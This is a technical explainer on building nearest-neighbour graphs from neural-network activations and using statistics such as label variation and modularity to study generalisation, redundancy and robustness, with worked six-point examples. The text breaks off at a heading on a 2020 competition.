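# Nearest-neighbour graphs of neural network activations as an interpretability tool

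## What a graph of activations is

A nearest-neighbour graph of activations shows which inputs produce similar activity inside a neural network. To build one, a researcher feeds a trained network a collection of inputs, such as a few hundred photographs, records the numbers that one stage of the network computes for each photograph, and draws a line between photographs whose numbers are close. Statistics computed from these lines describe how the network arranges its data. Researchers hope that this arrangement is related to how well the network works.

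### Layers, activations and latent spaces

A neural network is a function built by chaining simpler functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. A network with layers $f^1, f^2, \dots, f^L$ computes $f(x) = f^L(\dots f^2(f^1(x)))$ for an input $x$. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the output is close to the right answer on a set of examples called the training set.

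Each number in a layer's output is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. In image networks, the neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image form a channel. The list of all activations for one input at one layer is the input's representation at that layer. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space with $d$ axes. That space is the layer's latent space, and $d$ is the layer's width.

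It matters a little where in the network we take the list. Many image networks, including ResNets, group their layers into blocks and add shortcuts that carry a block's input around its layers. Rosar Kos Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, points out that a representation taken between two blocks contains everything the rest of the network needs to compute its output. A representation taken inside a block is missing the information that the shortcut is carrying.

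*Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2020) follows images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, through an 18-layer ResNet. Each image is represented by 3,072 numbers at the input, 32,768 at a layer in the middle and 512 just before the final classification. These are too many dimensions to plot, and they have no labels. Training constrains only the output, so a particular neuron need not represent a wheel or a patch of fur, and a second training run from different random weights can spread the same information over the neurons differently. Reading the coordinates one at a time is therefore slow and often fruitless. Rosar Kos Lassance proposes looking at the data points and their relationships instead, and a graph is the standard way to represent relationships.

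### What the graphs are meant to illuminate

Researchers have mostly put these graphs to work on three properties of networks.

Generalisation is performance on inputs outside the training set. The usual way to measure it is to hold back some labelled data and count how many of those examples the trained network classifies correctly. This leaves less data for training, and a graph statistic that needs only the training set is appealing largely because it avoids that loss. Lassance and colleagues add that held-out data from the same collection is a lenient test, since a network can do well on it and still fail on inputs that differ from those in the collection.

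A network is redundant if it has layers, channels or neurons that can be removed with little loss of performance. A layer may be redundant if every input has the same neighbours there as in the previous layer, but the only way to confirm this is to remove the layer and measure the network's performance.

A network is robust if its output stays stable when its input is disturbed. The disturbance may be accidental, such as bad weather or a faulty camera, or adversarial, meaning that an attacker computes it to force a mistake. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega define robustness in *Laplacian networks* (2021) as keeping the same decision under perturbation, whereas their 2020 paper requires the decision to be correct. A network that misclassifies a picture, and gives the same wrong answer when noise is added, is therefore robust by the 2021 definition but not by the 2020 one.

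### Nodes, edges and the Laplacian

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge may have a weight, which here is a number that increases with the similarity of the two nodes it joins. In an unweighted graph, every edge counts as 1. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, or 0 if there is none. The degree of a node is the sum of its row in $A$, which in an unweighted graph is the number of its neighbours.

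A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) graph connects each node to the $k$ nodes closest to it. Anyone building one has to choose $k$ and decide whether to drop neighbours that lie behind a closer one in a similar direction, as NNK graphs do.

In a made-up example, a layer has a single neuron, so each representation is one number, and the network receives six inputs. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 belong to class A and have activations 0, 1 and 2. Inputs 4, 5 and 6 belong to class B and have activations 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. With $k = 2$, an edge in the unweighted graph joins two points whenever at least one is among the other's two nearest neighbours.

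| Point | Class | Position | Two nearest points | Neighbours in the graph | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 3.5 | 5, 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 4.5 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 5.5 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 2 |

The graph has seven edges: 1-2, 1-3, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 4-6 and 5-6. Points 3 and 4 have three neighbours each because one point can be among another's two nearest without the reverse being true. For example, the edge 1-3 exists only because point 3 is among the two nearest to point 1. Point 1 is not among the two nearest to point 3, which is closer to point 4 (distance 1.5) than to point 1 (distance 2). Only the edge 3-4 connects the two classes.

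One more object does much of the work in this field. Put the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix $D$ and subtract the adjacency matrix. The result, $L = D - A$, is the graph Laplacian. For the six points it is

$$
L = \begin{pmatrix}
2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
-1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
-1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1\\
0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\
0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2
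\end{pmatrix}
$$

The Laplacian acts on a graph signal, which is a list $s$ with one value per node. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, give the ages of the people in a friendship network as an example. Multiply $L$ by $s$, and the third entry of the result is $3s_3 - s_1 - s_2 - s_4$, which is the same as $(s_3 - s_1) + (s_3 - s_2) + (s_3 - s_4)$: the total difference between node 3 and its neighbours. Multiply by $s$ once more and the differences become squares,

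$$
s^\top L s = \sum_{\text{edges } i\text{-}j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2 ,
$$

with each edge counted once. The sum is 0 when neighbours always agree, and it grows when strongly connected nodes have very different values. With class membership as the signal, this quantity becomes the label variation of the graph.

### Where the idea comes from

In a 2018 workshop paper, *An Inside Look at Deep Neural Networks using Graph Signal Processing*, Gripon, Ortega and Girault introduced the practice of following a network layer by layer with kNN graphs. In their thesis, Rosar Kos Lassance calls this paper the "cornerstone" of their interest in the subject. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues had already built kNN graphs over data samples in *MARGIN* (November 2017) to find influential or mislabelled examples, with the option of measuring closeness in a trained network's latent space. The review *Graph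 signal processing for machine learning* (2020) lists MARGIN as a first attempt to understand networks with these tools and the 2018 paper as the one that monitors intermediate representations.

### Inputs, neurons or tokens as nodes

The activations of one layer form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Comparing rows gives a graph whose nodes are inputs. Lassance and colleagues call this kind of graph, built over a batch of inputs, a latent geometry graph. Comparing columns instead gives a graph whose nodes are neurons, which shows which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

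In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) build graphs whose nodes are neurons, for models that answer questions about images. Such models split text and images into small pieces called tokens and compute a representation for each. The weight of an edge is the correlation between two neurons' activations across all the tokens of one image and question. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for models that process only text. These are not kNN graphs. To keep the computation manageable, He and colleagues keep only a fixed share of the correlations in the whole layer, the strongest 1% to 20%, so a well-connected neuron can have many edges and an isolated one none. They also correlate tokens with each other across neurons.

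The meaning of an edge depends on what the nodes represent. In *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), the nodes are attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one token to another. The paper distinguishes two kinds of connection between them. Structural connectivity is calculated from the weights alone and measures how strongly one head writes into the directions that a later head reads. Functional connectivity is the correlation between the heads' activity over a large body of text, and it can differ from structural connectivity.

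Graphs of inputs are clearly functional. A trained classifier processes two photographs separately, and no signal travels between them, so an edge records only that their activations are similar. Graphs of tokens are a harder case, because tokens in the same text exchange information, and an edge between two of them may or may not reflect that exchange.

### What the graph keeps and what it discards

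An unweighted kNN graph records only which points are near which others, not the directions between them. Reflecting the six points so that they run from right to left leaves the edges the same. In a wider layer, rotating the whole cloud of points changes every coordinate but no edges. So a graph can show that two classes have separated, but not which neurons separate them.

The graph also doesn't record absolute scale, so multiplying all six positions by a hundred leaves it unchanged. A bigger problem is that the distance between the classes can vary a good deal without changing the graph. Any gap between 0 and 2 gives the same seven edges. Just past a gap of 2, point 3 is closer to 1 than to 4, and point 4 is closer to 6 than to 3, so the edge 3-4 disappears and the graph splits into two separate triangles. Every larger gap gives the same two triangles.

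This pattern of long periods without change followed by sudden change is general. In *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations*, Reddy (2026) defines a point's margin as the distance to its $(k+1)$-th nearest neighbour minus the distance to its $k$-th, and proves that the point's set of $k$ nearest neighbours cannot change if no point moves by more than $\delta$ and the margin exceeds $4\delta$. If two points each move by at most $\delta$, the distance between them changes by at most $2\delta$. A neighbour can therefore get at most $2\delta$ farther away and a non-neighbour at most $2\delta$ closer, so together they can close a gap of at most $4\delta$.

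In the toy graph, point 3 has its second neighbour at distance 1.5 and its third at 2. The margin is 0.5, so if every point shifts by less than 0.125, point 3 keeps the same two nearest neighbours. This bound is tight, because moving points 1 and 4 right by 0.125 and point 3 left by the same amount makes both distances 1.75. The graph is discontinuous at such a tie, since the slightest further movement decides which edge exists. Points 3 and 4 have the smallest margins of the six and are also the closest to the other class, where one would most like the graph to be reliable.

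Reddy prefers to give every pair of points a weight that decreases smoothly with distance. In tests on ResNet-18 representations of CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, a summary of how classes connect was more stable under small disturbances when computed from these weights than from a kNN graph. Adding weights to the edges of a kNN graph restores some information about distance, but the list of neighbours still changes abruptly, and directions are lost either way.

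### Comparing layers of different width

The size of the graph depends on the number of inputs, not on the width of the layer, so graphs from layers of different widths can be compared. Lassance and colleagues illustrate this with 20 CIFAR-10 images, five from each of four classes, and $k = 5$. They build one graph from the 3,072 raw pixel values, one from the 32,768 activations in the middle of the network and one from the 512 near the end. Vectors of different lengths cannot be subtracted from one another, but all three graphs have the same 20 nodes, so their 20-by-20 adjacency matrices can be compared directly. In this small example, fewer edges connect images of different classes as depth increases. Graphs from two different networks can be compared in the same way, provided both networks receive the same inputs.

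Comparing edge weights takes more care than comparing lists of neighbours. Lassance and colleagues note that a similarity of 0.8 between activations with 512 coordinates need not mean the same thing as 0.8 between activations with 32,768. They therefore compare relative distances. If A lies 0.5 from B and 0.25 from C in one network, they treat a second network as having the same geometry when C is again half as far from A as B is. In practice, they divide each edge weight by the square roots of its two endpoints' degrees, which evens out the nodes' overall connection strength, though they concede that this is not ideal.

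An unweighted graph avoids the problem of units because it depends only on the ranking of distances. But in spaces with very many dimensions, the distances from a point to all the others tend to be similar, so the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th neighbours may be almost equally far away. Reddy argues that a small disturbance can then swap them, and some of the difference between two layers' graphs may come from such swaps.

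## Building the graph from activations

### From inputs to edges

The first choice is which inputs to use. *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses 500 images drawn at random from a test set, or 1,000 when the dataset has a hundred classes. *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Wise NNK Graphs* (Bonet, Ortega and colleagues, 2021) uses 1,000 training images, split equally among the classes. The number of inputs per class matters as much as the total because it limits how many same-class neighbours a point can have.

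The researcher then runs the inputs through the trained network and records the output of one layer. In an image network, this output is a stack of grids, one per channel, which can be flattened into a single list. For example, the 32,768 numbers in the middle of the ResNet-18 come from 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid. A wheel on the left of a picture activates different coordinates in the flattened list from the same wheel on the right, so the two pictures can look dissimilar. Averaging over positions avoids this but loses the layout. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) averages over the patches its image model divides each picture into, which leaves 768 numbers per image.

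Next comes a measure of similarity between two lists $x_i$ and $x_j$. The usual candidates are cosine similarity and the Gaussian kernel,

$$
\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|},
\qquad
K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).
$$

Lassance and colleagues use cosine similarity when activations cannot be negative, because it then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve directly as an edge weight. Otherwise they use a Gaussian kernel. *DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) uses cosine similarity for all activations, but adds 1 and halves the result so that it also lies between 0 and 1.

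Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. It would be useless on the six-point example, because the layer has one neuron and any two positive activations have a cosine of 1. Gaussian similarity depends on distance, and its width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls as distance grows. With $\sigma = 1$, points at distance 1 have similarity 0.607, points at distance 1.5 have 0.325, and points at distance 2 have 0.135. A different width would change these weights but not their order, so each point would keep the same $k$ nearest neighbours.

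Lu and colleagues replaced the cosine with the Pearson correlation, and their curves hardly changed. This is a mild test, since the Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean. It doesn't show how much the curves would change with Euclidean distance.

A kNN graph keeps the $k$ largest similarities for each point and sets the rest to zero. A radius graph instead joins two points whenever their distance is below a fixed $r$. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (Hehl, von Renesse and Weber, 2025) defines both kinds. On the six points, a radius of 1.2 gives four edges and separates the classes, 1.6 adds the edge 3-4, and 2.1 gives the same seven edges as the kNN graph with $k = 2$. A suitable radius depends on the scale of the activations, so a value that works for one layer may join every pair of points or none in another. The radius is also the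 same in dense and sparse regions. When Tětková and colleagues chose radii that gave about as many edges as their kNN graphs, the radius graphs split into many disconnected pieces.

A radius graph is symmetric by construction. For kNN graphs, Lassance et al., Hehl et al. and Tětková et al. all use the rule from the six-point example, which joins two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. A stricter rule would join them only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, which would remove edges 1-3 and 4-6 from the example.

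The last step, which is optional, is the normalisation by degree already described. In matrix form it is

$$
\hat A = D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}.
$$

In the unweighted six-point graph, normalisation gives edge 1-2 a weight of 1/2, because both its nodes have degree 2, and edge 3-4 a weight of 1/3, because both its nodes have degree 3. Edge 3-4 is the only edge between the classes, and it happens to get the lowest weight in the graph.

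### Non-negative kernel regression graphs

A kNN graph is built without considering where a point's neighbours lie relative to each other. If the activations of ten near-identical photographs lie on one side of a point, they can fill its neighbour list and exclude points on the other side. Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Neighborhood and Graph Constructions using Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, fix this by choosing the neighbours needed to reconstruct the point.

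Their method rests on a property of kernels such as the Gaussian: $K_{ij}$ equals the inner product of transformed versions $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ of the two points. Take a point $q$ and let $S$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours, which are now only candidates. NNK looks for non-negative weights $\theta$ that bring the weighted sum of the candidates as close as possible to $\phi_q$:

$$
\min_{\theta \ge 0}\ \Big\|\phi_q - \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i\phi_i\Big\|^2
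= \min_{\theta \ge 0}\ \left( K_{qq} - 2\,K_{S,q}^\top\theta + \theta^\top K_{S,S}\,\theta \right).
$$

The right-hand side contains only similarities, so there is no need to compute $\phi$. Candidates with a positive weight become neighbours, and that weight becomes the edge weight. Solving this for one point takes at most on the order of $k^3$ operations, in addition to the candidate search.

With two candidates $i$ and $j$ and a kernel between 0 and 1, such as the Gaussian, the answer is simple. Without the constraint, the weight of $j$ would be proportional to $K_{qj} - K_{ij}K_{qi}$. The first term is how similar $j$ is to $q$, and the second is how much of that similarity $i$ already accounts for. The weight of $i$ is the same with the letters swapped. Both are positive exactly when

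$$
K_{ij} < \frac{K_{qi}}{K_{qj}} < \frac{1}{K_{ij}} .
$$

Shekkizhar and Ortega call this the kernel ratio interval. If $i$ and $j$ are nearly identical, $K_{ij}$ is close to 1, the interval is narrow, and usually only the closer one remains a neighbour. If they are very different, the interval is wide and both can remain neighbours.

On the six points with $\sigma = 1$, point 1 has candidates 2 and 3. The ratio of its similarities to them is 0.607/0.135 = 4.5, which exceeds the upper limit of 1/0.607 = 1.65, so point 1 drops point 3. An ordinary regression would give point 3 a weight of −0.368, which the constraint raises to 0. Point 3 has candidates 2 and 4, on opposite sides. The similarity between these candidates is 0.044, so the interval runs from 0.044 to 22.8. The ratio for point 3 is 0.607/0.325 = 1.87, which falls inside this interval, so point 3 keeps both candidates.

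| Point | Candidates | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.607, 0 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.534, 0.534 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 0.593, 0.299 | 0.543 |

Points 4, 5 and 6 mirror points 3, 2 and 1. An edge's weight can differ depending on which end it is computed from. The edge 1-2 has a weight of 0.607 when computed from point 1 and 0.534 from point 2. Shekkizhar and Ortega keep the weight from the end with the smaller error, here 0.534. They present this rule as intuitive and leave its justification open. Their pseudocode also does not join two points when only one of them is a candidate for the other.

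The result is a chain, 1-2-3-4-5-6. NNK removes two edges within the classes and keeps the one between them, so the share of edges between classes rises from one in seven to one in five, although the activations are the same. Measurements from NNK and kNN graphs are therefore not directly comparable.

For the Gaussian kernel the condition has a geometric meaning. Taking logarithms of $K_{qi}K_{ij} < K_{qj}$ turns it into

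$$
\|x_q-x_j\|^2 < \|x_q-x_i\|^2+\|x_i-x_j\|^2 ,
$$

which holds when the triangle's angle at $i$ is less than a right angle. Picture a plane through $i$, perpendicular to the line from $q$ to $i$. If $j$ lies beyond the plane, $q$ drops it. The width $\sigma$ has cancelled, so with two candidates it affects the weights but not the choice of neighbours. Each neighbour contributes such a plane, and together the planes enclose $q$ in a polytope, a many-sided cell with flat faces. The neighbours sit on the faces, and NNK ignores what lies outside.

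The picture is exact for two candidates but only approximate for more. For example, suppose $q$ is at the origin of a plane, the candidates are at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.8, 0), and $\sigma = 1$. The third candidate passes the test against each of the others separately. But the first two together already account for a similarity of 0.285 between $q$ and the third, more than the actual 0.198, so the regression gives the third candidate weight zero. Bonet and colleagues also point out that a candidate that survives comparison with one neighbour may still be excluded because of a fourth point.

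NNK's main practical advantage is that the choice of $k$ matters less. Once the candidates cover all directions around a point, further candidates mostly fall outside the polytope, and the number of neighbours levels off. Shekkizhar and Ortega found that it levels off at a value related to the intrinsic dimension of the data. For points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the graph had about two edges per point. The six points lie on a line, and their chain has five edges, or just under one per point. Bonet and colleagues use the connection between neighbour count and intrinsic dimension to study redundancy, building a separate NNK graph for each channel.

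Shekkizhar and Ortega also tested the neighbourhoods by letting neighbours vote on a point's class. Over 70 public datasets, the average error was 16.3% with NNK and 18.1% with weighted kNN, both starting from 30 neighbours. NNK did worse on 17 datasets, 11 of them from a family in which some features are pure noise. Noise features tilt the planes, which can cut off informative points. These were ordinary datasets rather than activations, but a layer with many neurons irrelevant to the task could cause the same problem.

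### Sparse subspace graphs

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, also reconstruct each point from others, but the others need not be nearby. They assume that the representations lie on several flat subspaces through the origin, and that each point can be written as a combination of a few others from its own subspace. If the columns of $X$ are the representations, they look for a matrix of coefficients $C$ such that $X \approx XC$. The diagonal of $C$ must be zero so that no point can be used to reconstruct itself.

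Finding the smallest possible number of non-zero coefficients is computationally intractable in general. Saini and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of their absolute values, which also pushes most of them to zero:

$$
\min_{C}\ \|C\|_1+\frac{\tau}{2}\,\|X-XC\|_F^2
\qquad\text{with}\qquad C_{ii}=0 .
$$

The edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $|C_{ij}|+|C_{ji}|$. Instead of $k$, the method has a parameter $\tau$, which sets the penalty for poor reconstruction. Saini and colleagues use $\tau = 10$ and recommend values from 10 to 100.

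Such a graph can differ a lot from a kNN graph. Suppose a layer with two neurons gives the activations (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (0, 1), at distance 1.41. The sparse subspace method instead joins (1, 0) to (3, 0), because multiplying (3, 0) by 1/3 gives exactly (1, 0). It would also join (1, 0) to (−3, 0), because it takes the absolute value of the coefficient −1/3. An edge therefore means that two inputs lie in the same subspace, even if their activations are opposite. NNK would never join points for that reason. Saini and colleagues use the graphs to measure how strongly each layer groups inputs by class, and to compare layers.

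### How many neighbours, and how many inputs

The graph splits into disconnected pieces if $k$ is too small and connects dissimilar points if $k$ is too large, as the six-point example shows.

| $k$ | Edges | Edges between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 |

At $k = 1$, no path connects the two classes. At $k = 3$, nearly half the edges cross between them, because each point has only two others in its class and its third neighbour must come from the other class. Lassance and colleagues use this effect in their 20-image illustration, where five images per class and $k = 5$ guarantee that every image has at least one neighbour from another class.

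Large values of $k$ also create shortcuts. If the points lie along a horseshoe, a small $k$ gives a graph that follows the curve, while a large $k$ adds edges across the opening and makes the two tips neighbours, even though they are far apart along the curve. These shortcuts matter most for statistics based on shortest paths. Tětková and colleagues warn that too many neighbours bias such paths and too few make them noisy or break them.

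Having too few inputs does similar damage. If we remove points 2 and 5 from the example and keep $k = 2$, point 4 becomes one of point 1's two nearest neighbours, at distance 3.5. Three of the five edges now run between classes, compared with one of seven before, even though the layer is the same.

Lu and colleagues tested both settings on VGG16 and ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. They measured modularity, which is high when more edges connect images of the same class than expected by chance. With 500 images, the curves of modularity against depth almost coincided for $k$ = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. At $k$ = 100 to 400, modularity was lower, but the general trend across layers remained. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower values to edges between unrelated images. The class sizes support this explanation, because with 500 images in ten classes, each image shares its class with only about 49 others,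 so at $k = 100$ at least half of its neighbours must be from other classes.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of images from 200 to 5,000 with $k$ fixed at 3. Small samples lowered modularity in the early layers and made less difference in the last ones, and again the trend stayed the same. They conclude that modularity is reliable under these choices. That is a fair conclusion about the shape of the curve, but modularity in the early layers depends on sample size, so values from papers with different sample sizes aren't directly comparable.

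Tětková and colleagues tested $k$ = 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 5,000 images from 100 classes, using a fine-tuned image model. They measured graph convexity, the extent to which shortest paths between members of a class stay inside the class. The choice of $k$ made a negligible difference, and they settled on 10. They found a much larger difference when they replaced kNN graphs with radius graphs, because they scored pairs with no path between them as zero, which lowered the average. When they left out the unconnected pairs, the two constructions agreed closely. With about 50 images per class, even $k = 20$ was well below the number of other images in the class, so this test doesn't cover the larger values of $k$ at which problems start.

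### High dimension and hubs

Distances can become very similar in high dimension. Suppose the 512 activations near the end of the ResNet-18 were independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The distance between two inputs would then average about 32, with a standard deviation of about 1. For the 32,768 activations in the middle of the network, the average would be 256, but the standard deviation would still be about 1. Nearly all inputs would be almost equally far apart, and differences of less than one per cent would determine which were nearest neighbours.

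High dimension is less of a problem for real activations, because their coordinates are far from independent. Bonet and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the intrinsic dimension of deep representations was much smaller than the layer's width. Still, Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance work less well in high dimension, and they leave a better understanding of the effect to future work.

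A theorem by Hehl and colleagues gives an idea of how much near-ties cost. They consider a layer with random weights and no nonlinear rule, and prove that if it is wide enough, it very probably leaves the kNN graph unchanged. The condition is that for every point, the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour is at most $(1-\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$ times the squared distance to the next one. For $N$ points and a layer of width $m$, the probability that the graph survives is then at least

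$$
1-N(N-1)\,e^{-m(\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3)/4}.
$$

With 500 inputs, if the next neighbour is always at least 11% farther away ($\epsilon = 0.1$), the bound becomes informative at a width of about 5,500 neurons. If it is only 1% farther ($\epsilon = 0.01$), the required width is about 500,000. The graph may well be preserved in narrower layers, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

High-dimensional data also tends to produce hubs, which are points that appear on the neighbour lists of very many others. A point appears on $k$ lists on average, but some points can appear on hundreds and others on none. If the graph joins two points whenever either lists the other, a hub is connected to every point that lists it, so any two of those points are at most two steps apart, however different their inputs are.

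Tětková and colleagues checked for hubness in models of images, sound, text, body movement and blood cells. They measured how unevenly appearances in neighbour lists were distributed, using skewness and a Robin Hood score, which is the share of appearances that one would have to redistribute to make all points equal. They found only mild hubness in most cases and left it uncorrected because the available corrections could introduce biases. Most of their representations had 768 coordinates, so the finding may not extend to flattened layers with tens of thousands. Dividing edge weights by degree makes a hub's edges lighter but doesn't remove them, so the shortcuts through the hub remain in an unweighted graph.

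## Counting edges between classes

If a layer has separated the classes of its inputs, few edges in its graph should join inputs of different classes. Label variation measures the total weight of these edges, and modularity compares that total with the total expected by chance.

### Label variation

Label variation uses class membership as the graph signal. Let $V$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column $v_c$ per class, with a 1 where the input belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. In the six-point example, the column for class A is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the column for class B is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Lassance and colleagues define label variation as

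$$
\sigma = \operatorname{tr}(V^\top L V) = \sum_{c} v_c^\top L\, v_c ,
$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each term of the sum is the quantity $s^\top L s$ from the first section. It adds up the weights of the edges that have exactly one end in class $c$. For class A, the only such edge is 3-4, so the term is 1. The term for class B counts the same edge again, so the label variation is 2. In general, it is twice the total weight of the edges between classes.

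*Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (Lassance, Béthune and colleagues, 2020) writes the same quantity as a sum over ordered pairs, which counts 3-4 and 4-3 separately and gives 4 for the six points. The factor of two doesn't change how networks rank within one paper that uses a single formula, but it matters when comparing values from two papers.

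Label variation is 0 exactly when no edge joins two classes. Other values are harder to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance. Nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six points have different classes, so if we shuffled the labels, we would expect 4.2 of the seven edges to join two classes, and a label variation of 8.4. With 500 inputs split equally among ten classes, about 90% of edges would join two classes by chance.

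Label variation also depends on the number of edges, since a denser graph has more edges that can cross between classes. Rosar Kos Lassance therefore divides it by an upper bound, $2MCk$, where $M$ is the number of inputs per class and $C$ is the number of classes. For the six points this gives 2/24, or about 0.08.

### Modularity

Modularity has the correction for chance built in:

$$
Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j).
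$$

Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, $m$ is the total edge weight with each edge counted once, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes have the same class and 0 otherwise. The term $d_i d_j/2m$ is the expected weight between $i$ and $j$ if edges are placed at random while every node keeps its degree.

In the six-point graph, six of the seven edges lie inside a class. Each class has half of the total degree, so random placement would put $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ of the edge weight inside classes. The modularity is 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14, or about 0.36.

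Anyone reproducing published values should check the normalisation. Lu and colleagues write the formula with $W$ in place of $m$ and define $W$ as the sum of $A_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$, which counts every edge twice. As written, their formula gives 0.30 for the six points.

The two statistics are closely related. If $d_c$ is the total degree of the nodes in class $c$, then

$$
Q = 1-\frac{\sigma}{2m}-\sum_c\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2 .
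$$

Both statistics therefore rank two graphs in the same order of class separation if the graphs have the same total weight and the same class shares. The equation also implies that when all $C$ classes have equal shares of the degree, modularity $Q$ cannot exceed $1-1/C$, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

| Graph of the six points | Edges | Edges between classes | Label variation | Modularity |
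|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $k=2$ | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| $k=3$ | 11 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| $k=2$, gap between classes above 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Once the classes have no edges between them, neither statistic can register further separation.

### Changes with depth and during training

In the 20-image example of Lassance and colleagues, label variation was lowest near the end of the network. However, the network had been trained to classify those images, so the example gives little evidence about how it arranges new ones.

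Lu and colleagues used test images, which makes their result more informative. They built graphs with $k=3$ and 500 inputs for ResNets and for VGG networks, which are chains of layers without shortcuts, and repeated each measurement five times. Modularity generally rose with depth, so later layers group by class even images the network wasn't trained on.

The rise was uneven, with more plateaus and dips in deeper networks. In VGG networks, the plateau came in the last layers and was shorter on harder datasets. In ResNets, plateaus and dips came mostly where the same kind of block repeats many times. ResNets with 101 and 152 layers had them in the middle when trained on 50 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but not when trained on the full collection. Lu and colleagues conclude that plateaus appear when a network is large relative to its dataset, because many successive layers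 then refine the representations only slightly.

Modularity's ceiling may also explain some of these plateaus. If nearly all of an image's neighbours already share its class, a further layer can push the classes apart without changing modularity. This might explain a plateau in the last layers of a network trained on ten classes, but not dips in the middle. Lu and colleagues tested their own explanation by removing layers, an experiment that belongs with the other work on redundancy.

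They also tracked modularity in a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 over the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data). It barely changed in the early layers, but in the late layers it rose almost in proportion to test accuracy. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, since training raises both at once.

The sparse subspace graphs show a similar pattern. Saini and colleagues computed them at every epoch for a 121-layer DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Modularity again rose with depth on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it levelled off sooner in the early layers. Levelling off sooner doesn't by itself show that early layers finish learning first, because a layer that hardly separates classes has little modularity to gain. But the early layers' graphs also approached their end-of-training state sooner. Every 30 epochs, Saini and colleagues cut the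 learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At each cut the graphs jumped towards their final state, with larger jumps in the deeper layers.

### First attempts at prediction

Rosar Kos Lassance describes a 2018 paper in which Gripon, Ortega and Girault looked for signs of poor generalisation in graphs of training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with a tenth of the usual channels, without the standard measures against overfitting, and with random labels. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training set that don't carry over to new data. The last three representations had similar label variation in the normally trained network, but differed clearly in the other three networks.

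Rosar Kos Lassance's thesis quantifies this observation with the smoothness gap, which is the difference in label variation between the network's output and the layer before it. The thesis builds each graph from 50 images per class with $k=20$ and averages over ten random samples of images. A linear regression on the smoothness gap explained 68% of the variance in test accuracy when the amount of training data varied, and 84% when the number of channels varied.

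Network size alone explained 50% of the variance, so it could also explain the second result. The thesis therefore includes another experiment, which varied the number of channels independently in each layer. Network size then explained only 14% of the variance, while the smoothness gap still explained 67%, so the gap measured more than size. But all these networks shared one architecture and one dataset, and Rosar Kos Lassance chose $k=20$ after trying several values because it gave the most consistent results. He warns that the correlation may be a by-product of poor experimental design.

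### The 2020 competition

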